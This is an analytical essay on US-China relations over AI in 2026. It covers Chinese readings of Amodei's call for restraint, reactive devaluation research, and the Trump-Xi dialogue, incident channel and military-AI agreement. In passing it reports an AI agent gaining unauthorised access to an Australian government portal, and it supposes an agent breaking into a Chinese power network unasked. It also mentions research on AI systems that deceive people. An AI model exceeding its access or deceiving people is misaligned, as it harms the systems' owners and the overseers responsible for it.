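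## Why China reads American calls for AI restraint as containment

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei asked American AI companies to slow down and Washington to keep advanced chips from China. Chinese critics answered within a day, and most of them wrote about the chips. They saw his proposals as containment, a policy of limiting a rival's growth in power. Amodei had said explicitly that his measures would slow China's progress and widen America's lead.

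### Official statements and newspaper comment

Western reports often quote Chinese ministries and the *Global Times* side by side. The newspaper belongs to the Communist Party's *People's Daily* group and is usually more combative than Chinese diplomats, so its comments are a weaker guide to policy than the ministries' statements.

| September 2026 | Speaker | Official? | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
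| 9th | Commerce ministry | Yes | American accusations of copying show a pursuit of technological hegemony |
| 13th | *Global Times* editorial | No | Amodei's essay is a "Cold War playbook" |
| 14th | Foreign ministry | Yes | Fear-mongering hampers the global governance of AI |
| 15th | Foreign ministry | Yes | The world needs stronger safeguards to keep AI under control |
| 16th | Experts in the *Global Times* | No | Americans for and against a slowdown both want to contain China |

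Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would serve nobody's interest, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Wu and Cao (2026), in *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益*, quote milder Chinese wording, which translates as "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". The reporter's question had mentioned both the call for a slowdown and Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger the United States, so Guo may have been objecting to talk of a Chinese threat as much as to talk of dangerous AI.

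Guo was clearer the next day, when a reporter asked how China assessed the risks. The ministry had rejected the American warning a day earlier, but he now accepted part of the reason for it. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports him saying that the speed of AI's development made it more important to strengthen safeguards "to prevent it from getting out of control". He also pointed to a new version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the authorities had published on the 14th.

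The commerce ministry made its remark about hegemony three days before Amodei's essay appeared, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), although some accounts treat it as a reply to him. The ministry was answering American security agencies that had accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. It called distillation a normal technique and said that some American companies had used it on Chinese models. Officials were already complaining of hegemony, so they cannot have got the idea from Amodei's wording. Milder language might have spared him some criticism, but the complaint would have remained.

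The *Global Times* went further than either ministry. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) quotes its editorial saying the essay's true agenda was to curb China's AI and protect American dominance. But the Chinese text of the editorial also calls loss of control a problem facing all humanity and argues that shutting China out would make the problem worse.

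Three days later, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) carried comments from Chinese experts who saw little difference between Amodei and his American opponents. One opponent, House Speaker Mike Johnson, had said that the United States would lose its edge over China if it adopted a moratorium. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that companies all wanted others to slow down "while they keep running".

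The experts were right that both camps wanted the United States to stay ahead. But the camps disagreed about whether AI itself was dangerous enough to justify new laws, and even about whether to sell chips to China.

### Why the suspicion is reasonable

American warnings about AI reach Chinese officials along with American restrictions. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai has followed several American bills on chips and the theft of AI models, and noted that they passed committee by wide margins with bipartisan support. In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing's question is what its help with the safety of the most advanced AI would consist of if the United States denies it the computing power to build such systems.

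Measures that Americans describe as safety precautions can raise the same doubt. In July Hu Dingkun wrote in the state-run *Science and Technology Daily* that the US Commerce Department had put export controls on two Anthropic models in June and for a time barred all foreign institutions and citizens from using them. Later in June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to partners that the American government had vetted. Hu called this an "America First" policy carried out in the name of safety. The US government may well have thought the models were dangerous, but to a foreign user a safety restriction looks much like an attempt to keep a valuable product at home.

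Anthropic also tied the two messages together in a paper on who might lead in AI by 2028. It argued that engagement with China on safety was most likely to succeed if democracies were ahead, and warned of what would happen if Washington failed to close the loopholes that give China access to computing power. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) criticized the company for advising tougher measures in May instead of advocating dialogue. The newspaper sees the restrictions as a refusal to cooperate, although Anthropic considers them a way to achieve cooperation.

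Anthropic's commercial interests make its advice easier to dismiss. Xiao Qian, an AI governance expert at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told the Global Times that Anthropic faced growing competition from Chinese open models and wanted to protect its advantage. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that a company gains political importance and a higher valuation when people think its product will decide the fate of nations. Some American investors and journalists suspected the same motives. A commercial motive does not make a warning false, though, and Liu added that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

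A joint pause would also prolong an existing lead. If China's best models were six months behind America's and gained one month on them every quarter, China would catch up in 18 months. A one-year pause by both countries would extend that to 30 months. If chip controls also halved China's rate of catching up after the pause, it would take four years.

But a slowdown by American companies alone would help China catch up. If they stopped for six months while Chinese companies carried on, China would draw level by the end of the pause. Amodei asked American companies to move first, so the charge of containment fits the chip restrictions he supports much better than it fits the slowdown.

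American speakers who were not addressing China made the suspicion worse. On 9 September, four days before his readers heard about Amodei's concern for humanity, Hu Xijin, a former editor of the *Global Times*, wrote about Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter if China got ahead in AI. Hu recognised that Bessent might have been trying to overcome local opposition to American data centres, but still took the remark as a sign of panic. He also cited a CNAS report that, by his account, urged Washington to consider military strikes on Chinese data centres if China seemed likely to reach AGI first. Hu admitted that a think tank does not make policy, but he thought the report revealed what American strategists were prepared to do, and he advised China to prepare for the worst.

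### The experiments on reactive devaluation

Reactive devaluation may have added to the suspicion. The psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger discussed it in *Barriers to Conflict Resolution* (1991). In the disarmament experiment that Ghosn and Bayram cite, interviewers showed passers-by in the United States a real proposal by Mikhail Gorbachev for both superpowers to halve their long-range nuclear weapons immediately and eliminate the rest over about 15 years.

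Among people who heard that the plan was Gorbachev's, 44% thought it was neutral or good for the United States, compared with 90% of those who believed Ronald Reagan had proposed it and 80% of those who believed unnamed strategic analysts had.

Ross and his colleagues found something similar at Stanford University, where students wanted the university to sell its shares in companies that did business in South Africa. The students compared two partial concessions. The university could immediately sell its shares in companies that dealt with the South African police or army, or it could sell everything after two years if apartheid had not begun to end. When neither seemed imminent, 69% thought the immediate sale was the bigger concession. This rose to 85% among students who heard that the university was about to adopt the two-year deadline, and fell to 40% among those who heard it was about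 to adopt the immediate sale. The students thought less of whichever plan the university was ready to offer. If governments react the same way, Beijing might lose interest in a concession on chips once Washington offered it.

Some of this discounting is rational, because a proposal is evidence of what its author wants. Suppose half of all possible plans for slowing AI would favour the United States, and an American company would publish 90% of those but only 30% of the rest. A plan the company publishes then has a 75% chance of favouring the United States (0.45 ÷ 0.60). If a group of scientists were equally likely to publish either kind, the chance would stay at 50%. A Chinese official could therefore reasonably trust the scientists more without being prejudiced. The passers-by may have reasoned about Gorbachev in the same way.

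The experiments therefore show that authorship matters, but not that people were wrong to care about it. The participants were also ordinary citizens and students, none of them Chinese. The text of the essay gave Chinese officials plenty to object to in September 2026, regardless of who wrote it. Reactive devaluation may have made their response harsher, but they would probably have rejected the chip controls from any author.

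### How Chinese engineers heard it

Zhang found many Chinese AI engineers furious, although they might have been expected to understand Amodei best because they read American research, use American tools and meet their American counterparts at conferences. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher who wrote that he had been pushed into an arms race, also wrote that if Anthropic permanently controlled the most advanced AI, it would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. His post spread widely, and several Chinese news outlets, one of them state-owned, covered it sympathetically. Most of the comments Zhang read supported him, and some people called Anthropic "techno-fascist".

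Zhang points out that the comparison with Hitler is offensive, but it follows the same reasoning as the refugee physicists' argument in 1939. Liu thought that AI would soon be enormously powerful, feared what a particular rival would do with it and concluded that his own side had to keep up. This is strategic-prize framing with an American company as the enemy. Liu already expected AI to match his own specialised programming within six months to a year, so convincing him that AGI was near would only have given him another reason to continue.

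Zhang thinks that many Chinese observers fail to see how sincere the Americans are. At a conference in Seoul that summer, she told a Chinese man who had worked around AI for years that Amodei supports export controls because he believes AI will bring great power and democracies should therefore lead. The man asked whether that was really all. Zhang writes that political analysts in Beijing look for the explanation in company accounts and opinion polls, and expect to find a coordinated plan against China.

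This evidence comes from one conversation, one popular post and the people who chose to comment on it, and online anger can exaggerate what a profession thinks. Still, it suggests that learning Amodei was sincere would not necessarily reassure Chinese listeners. An opponent who sincerely believes that their government must never lead in AI has less to offer them than one who wants market share and may accept a bargain.

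### Chinese arguments for restraint

Some Chinese scholars criticise the race and want cooperation on its dangers. Xiao argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that describing AI development as a race ignores how far China and the United States still depend on shared supply chains, researchers and open software. This description makes speed the priority, so companies and governments share less information about risks, and it leads officials to interpret a rival's precautions as hostile moves. Well-intentioned proposals for cooperation meet the same distrust, which is roughly what happened to Amodei's.

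Xiao also describes a danger that does not depend on superintelligence. If one country's AI system fails during a crisis, the other may mistake the failure for an attack, and AI works so quickly that officials may have little time to find out what happened. Both governments would benefit from a way to explain such accidents to each other. Xiao considers sweeping agreements unrealistic for now and recommends exchanges on how to test AI, joint exercises and an agreed vocabulary. These measures are easy to accept because they restrict neither country, but for the same reason they would not stop either from building a system it could not control.

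Xiao also accused Anthropic of protecting its business, which shows that someone can want cooperation on AI safety and still distrust the American company asking for it.

Other Chinese scientists more directly share the fear of losing control of AI. The red lines that Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio's group proposed in Beijing in 2024 would forbid AI systems from improving themselves without human approval, which is close to what Amodei worries about. According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), both men attended when the group met again in Shanghai in July 2025 to discuss AI systems that deceive people. These scientists accepted a limit on AI that came without a demand for tighter chip controls, though people who already worried about these risks were the most likely to attend.

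Chinese officials worry about AI too, but often about other dangers. ABC News reports that the head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks. He may not have meant rogue AI, since such a ministry also worries about spies and political unrest. Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026) reports a warning from Liu Bin, an assistant foreign minister, that conflict would follow if a few countries and companies monopolised AI. He too was describing a danger to the whole world, but the danger he described was somebody getting too far ahead. An American plan to widen the lead cannot remove that danger, and Chinese listeners may well see the plan as its cause.

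### The same suspicion in Washington

American officials distrust Chinese calls for cooperation in much the same way. China Focus notes that the AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs American agencies to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that govern AI. At the UN Security Council that September, China endorsed multilateral oversight, while the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance". Trump has said that efforts to regulate AI would help China, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

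Americans who warn about AI also face this suspicion, as the criticism of Bernie Sanders's panel with two Chinese scientists showed. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) describes a theory that Chinese propaganda is partly behind local opposition to American data centres, but calls the idea that China is a significant cause far-fetched. Washington may therefore suspect Americans who ask for restraint of working for China, while Beijing may suspect them of trying to contain it.

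Americans do have reason to be cautious. China wants the United States to loosen its chip controls, so an American official may reasonably ask whether safety talks are a way to achieve that. China's commerce ministry offered talks on AI "based on the principles of equality", but in the same statement it threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies over distillation. A delay would also help China, because its companies could use the time to develop their own chips. And Beijing wants the UN to be the main forum for governing AI, perhaps partly because many governments there resent American dominance.

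The events of September 2026 fit this theory badly. If Beijing mainly wanted to gain time, it should have welcomed a proposal for American companies to slow down. Its spokesman, Guo, could have praised that half of the essay and rejected the restrictions on chips, but he criticised the whole exercise. He may have been answering an insult, and one press conference is not enough to show what Beijing wants. Still, anyone who thinks that every Chinese statement about AI safety is a trick to slow America down has to explain why China passed up an easy chance to encourage a slowdown.

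Some Chinese officials and former officials have been more encouraging. Three days after the essay appeared, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI because the need for it was growing.

### What would make a call for restraint credible

The remedy with the best experimental support is to have someone else make the proposal. In Ross and Stillinger's work, the disarmament plan won almost as much approval when it was attributed to unnamed analysts as when it was attributed to Reagan. This suggests that Beijing would give a call for restraint a fairer hearing if it came from neutral or Chinese scientists than if it came from the head of an American AI company. One example of a text with different authorship is the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for AI safety that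 88 people from 11 countries signed in 2025.

It is hard to find an author whom both governments consider neutral. Beijing likes the UN, but the Trump administration does not. China Focus points out that Chinese research institutions are often close to the state, so Western researchers wonder whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent opinion. A Chinese co-author could therefore make a proposal more acceptable in Beijing but less acceptable in Washington.

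Verification has the best historical support. Touring the former American germ-weapons sites convinced Ken Alibek that the program had ended, which Nixon's announcement had not done, and the INF Treaty relied on inspectors from both sides. But inspection can't make a proposal acceptable if the other side considers it unfair. Soviet officials in 1946 treated American demands for inspection as one more reason for distrust. Amodei has offered to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, but Chinese officials would learn little from these evaluators unless China had some say in choosing them.

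The argument that a sacrifice makes the sender more believable is mostly theoretical. Suppose a company whose plan favours the United States would stop its own work for several months only 10% of the time, while a company whose plan is fair would do so 50% of the time. If the company in the earlier example did stop, the chance that its plan favours the United States would fall from 75% to about 38%. Soviet disbelief in Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons is a warning that rivals may dismiss signals that require little sacrifice.

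Ma Jihua's September prediction that no company would slow down was at least partly wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back some training, though Lifland expects Anthropic's delay to make little difference. A sceptic in Beijing could call that a token gesture, particularly while Anthropic is still lobbying for tighter controls. Offering to relax some of those controls in return for inspections would be much harder to dismiss, but it would give up part of the lead that Amodei relies on.

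The evidence for equal limits is the weakest, partly because "equal" can mean several things. A pause of the same length for both countries would keep the country that is behind from catching up, while a ceiling that neither has reached would let it catch up before stopping, so China should prefer a ceiling and the United States a pause. The INF Treaty set an equal limit of zero, although the Soviet Union had to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States to reach it. Moscow accepted the treaty for many reasons, and no experiment seems to have varied the fairness of an AI agreement while keeping its proposer the same. Still, Moscow's rejection of the Baruch Plan makes it hard to believe that Beijing would accept terms as unequal.

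Samm Sacks suggested that Trump and Xi did not need a formal agreement and could create political space simply by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. Neither leader would have to accept the other's plan or admit that the other had been right. Such a statement would require little sacrifice, so it could not show that either government was ready to hold back. But it would let officials on both sides discuss the danger without seeming to work for the rival.

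## The Trump–Xi agreements on AI in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. They agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, open a channel for reporting incidents and keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. These agreements went slightly further than the simple acknowledgement of shared risk that Samm Sacks had suggested.

### Three meetings

When Trump visited Beijing in May, the United States and China agreed to begin official talks on AI. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that, as major AI powers, the two countries should work together to develop and govern the technology, according to Guancha. Two months later, the two governments had announced few details, as Chow (2026) noted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*.

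American and Chinese officials had already discussed the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The first session of the new dialogue took place during trade negotiations in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, met He Lifeng, the vice-premier who leads China's trade negotiators. According to the Chinese commerce ministry, they exchanged views on the risks and benefits of AI (Li, 2026, *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US*). The Americans also proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, which followed the talks, the governments announced that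 they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for incidents.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

| Meeting | What the two sides agreed on AI | What they left open |
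|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | To hold official talks | Nearly all the details |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | What counts as an incident, and what follows an alert |
| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in military decisions | How the rule will work |

Neither country promised to slow down AI development, limit the abilities of its systems or let the other check its conduct.

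The September session of the dialogue led to little more than the plan for a channel and a promise to meet again. The second session was due by the end of November. It had not taken place by November 17, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but it is unclear whether officials held a separate session there or later in the month.

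### What an incident channel could do

Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into the network of a Chinese power company, though nobody told it to. Chinese engineers trace the intrusion to American servers during a crisis over Taiwan, and their government has to decide whether it is under attack. A quick American warning that the agent was out of control would give Beijing a reason to wait. The warning would need evidence, because a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. The Americans could, for example, provide technical data that helped the Chinese shut the agent out.

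Something similar has already happened to Australia, a friendly country. In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to one of its government portals, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

Warning a rival has a drawback, though, because it reveals that a state's own systems have failed and perhaps how. In the earlier worked example, each state lost 100 in a catastrophe. If both states are racing and each one's honest reports would reduce the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point, each one's reports are worth 0.5 to itself and 0.5 to its rival.

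- If reporting costs a state 0.3, it should report whatever its rival does.
- If reporting costs 0.8, a state that reports alone loses 0.3, but if both report, each gains 0.2. This is a small prisoner's dilemma.
- If reporting costs more than 1, both states are better off keeping quiet.

A fault in a commercial chatbot probably belongs in the first group, and the failure of a secret military system in the last. A clear definition of "incident" would help most in the middle group, because a state that hid an incident would know that its rival could later accuse it of breaking a promise. The governments have not published a definition. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what the two sides would tell each other.

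Even perfect reporting would not end the race in this example. If the chance of catastrophe when both states race falls from 10% to 9%, each still does better by racing.

### People in military decisions

Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement as meaning that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", but also that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first description would cover a small drone choosing a target, but the second probably would not. "Involved" is vague, since it could describe a general who weighs the evidence for an hour or an officer who approves a computer's recommendation in seconds. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

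It would also be hard to verify. Inspectors could count missiles under the INF Treaty, but a command system that waits for human approval may look just like one that doesn't, and engineers can change the software after the inspectors leave.

The promise could still be useful. Rendall and colleagues feared that a weaker state might let computers decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and officers who oppose such a plan could now cite their president's commitment. But neither government seems to have given up anything it wanted, since commanders have their own reasons not to let a machine start a war.

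### One agreement under two names

The two governments published nearly identical descriptions of the September agreement, but they used different names for the technology. The White House's wording comes from Stan, and the Chinese wording comes from *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

| | White House | Chinese government |
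|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The White House also said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list does not mention this and uses "AI" throughout.

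Trump uses the term in the dialogue's American name to mean AI in general, whereas researchers use it for systems far more capable than people. The name is therefore not evidence that the two governments agreed to discuss losing control of such systems, though the dialogue may cover this.

The governments had also described their May summit differently. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, observes that Washington advertised practical deals while Beijing advertised a doctrine of "strategic stability", and calls the result a "mutually useful ambiguity". The vague wording let each president present the agreement at home as a success, but it will be less useful if officials have to decide what they promised after an incident.

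The governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. In October Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). China therefore has a reason to treat the dialogue as a first step toward global rules. Before Wang's call, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had written that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

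### Xi on control and Trump on winning

At the September summit, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to ensure that AI was "always under human control". Earlier that month, Trump had told reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins with AI wins." ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports both remarks. At the time of the summit, Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

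What each leader said probably affected how easily his government could go further. Xi could accept a safety measure without contradicting himself, whereas Trump would have had to explain why it did not endanger the lead he had promised to protect. This does not show that China was ready for restraint and only the United States stood in the way. Xi offered no limit on Chinese AI, and a government that meant to race could also call for human control. China also has more to gain from talk of common safeguards while it is behind in chips.

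### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent had described AI as a prize for much of the year. In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026). Less than two weeks before he led the first session of the dialogue, he said that nothing else would matter if China won.

On 10 November he spoke at a dinner in New York to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a group that promotes ties between the two countries. He said the new dialogue would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the countries and said their interests would not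 always coincide.

News outlets reported the speech quite differently. The Straits Times ran a Reuters report that opened with the warning about illusions. In *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, Shi and Liu (2026) of the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported the shared risks and the presidents' friendship but left out the warning. In *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties*, Sedensky (2026) of the Associated Press covered the speech as a trade story and did not mention AI.

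Xinhua's version was friendlier than the speech. In September the *Global Times* had picked out the hostile parts of Amodei's essay, but Xinhua was writing a week before a summit in China and had good reason to stress agreement. Chinese editors therefore choose what readers learn of an American message partly according to what they want from relations with the United States at the time. Chinese officials depended less on the editors because their ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner.

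Bessent came closer to the hybrid framing after Shenzhen. In his interview of 20 November, he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent insisted that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition".

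### Did fear of catastrophe produce the agreements?

The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the warnings of September contributed to the agreements. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Another researcher at the company put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at 10%. Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI announced they were holding back some of their work. On 14 September, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributed AI's place at the top of the summit agenda to concern about catastrophic risks. ABC News thought the companies' remarks had helped set the stage for the summit.

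But the governments had already agreed in May to hold talks, and in late July Asia Times (2026) reported that the risks of advanced AI and the protection of intellectual property would top the September agenda. The September warnings may have kept AI on that agenda and made an agreement more urgent, but they did not start the dialogue.

A more likely cause of the talks is an earlier alarm over Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattacks that Anthropic released in April. Chow reports that the release heightened official concern in both countries. If that concern led to the talks, a shared danger helped produce them, but officials could already see that danger in existing systems and didn't need to believe that AI might one day wipe out humanity.

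Trade may also explain the dialogue. It is part of the two countries' trade negotiations, and the commerce ministry listed it among ten results that included tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. The foreign ministry listed it alongside cooperation against drugs and the loan of two pandas to Zoo Atlanta. Both presidents wanted a successful visit, and a dialogue is easy to announce. Because it is part of the trade talks, it is led by senior leaders who meet often, but a dispute over tariffs might also interrupt it. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

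Governments can also want talks for purely competitive reasons. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat who handled export controls in Beijing, said in July that dialogue shows the United States where Chinese AI is succeeding and failing. She added that anyone who stays away loses the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. A government that cared only about winning could accept her argument, so a government's agreement to talk is weak evidence that it fears a common danger.

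Each side also explained the other's interest in talks in a way that flattered itself. Bessent said in June that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead. Chinese commentators wrote that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Bessent's explanation might account for China's willingness to talk, but it cannot account for Washington's.

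The agreements' provisions for alerts about security incidents and a rule about military decisions fit worries about cyberattacks and accidental war better than fear of extinction. Governments moved mainly by that fear would probably have discussed limits on AI that improves itself, the danger that most worried Amodei. Trump had also dismissed the existential warnings as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, though he may still have wanted to answer public concern before the November elections.

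On this evidence, fear of catastrophe was probably a minor cause of the dialogue. It may have had more influence on the incident channel, since few details of the channel were public in July. An American draft of the channel from before September would be strong evidence against that influence too.

### Cooperation at a low price

The events of 2026 show that a government can call AI a prize and still cooperate with its rival on the dangers. Bessent did both, sometimes in the same speech. Chip controls, an agreement on military AI and a call to stay ahead came within one week in November.

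But all three agreements require little of either country. A dialogue restricts nobody, each government decides for itself what to report, and both sides probably meant to keep people in charge of major military operations anyway. Sarah Kreps, who had argued for developing AGI quickly, told ABC News that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but that the value they placed on AI in global competition made "aggressive action together" very difficult. Trump's stated reason for resisting guardrails was to preserve the American lead. If he meant it, the belief that AI is a strategic prize still left room for cooperation but helped limit it to agreements that required little.

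Some commentators have compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline, a comparison that suggests small steps can come before larger ones. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. But the Cuban missile crisis had given them a reason to do both, so the hotline may not have made the treaty more likely. Both countries' arsenals also kept growing.

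Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. If they agreed to share test results for unreleased models, each country would be exposing its most advanced work to its main competitor. That would be a better indication of whether either is prepared to give something up than another promise to talk, which would reveal little.
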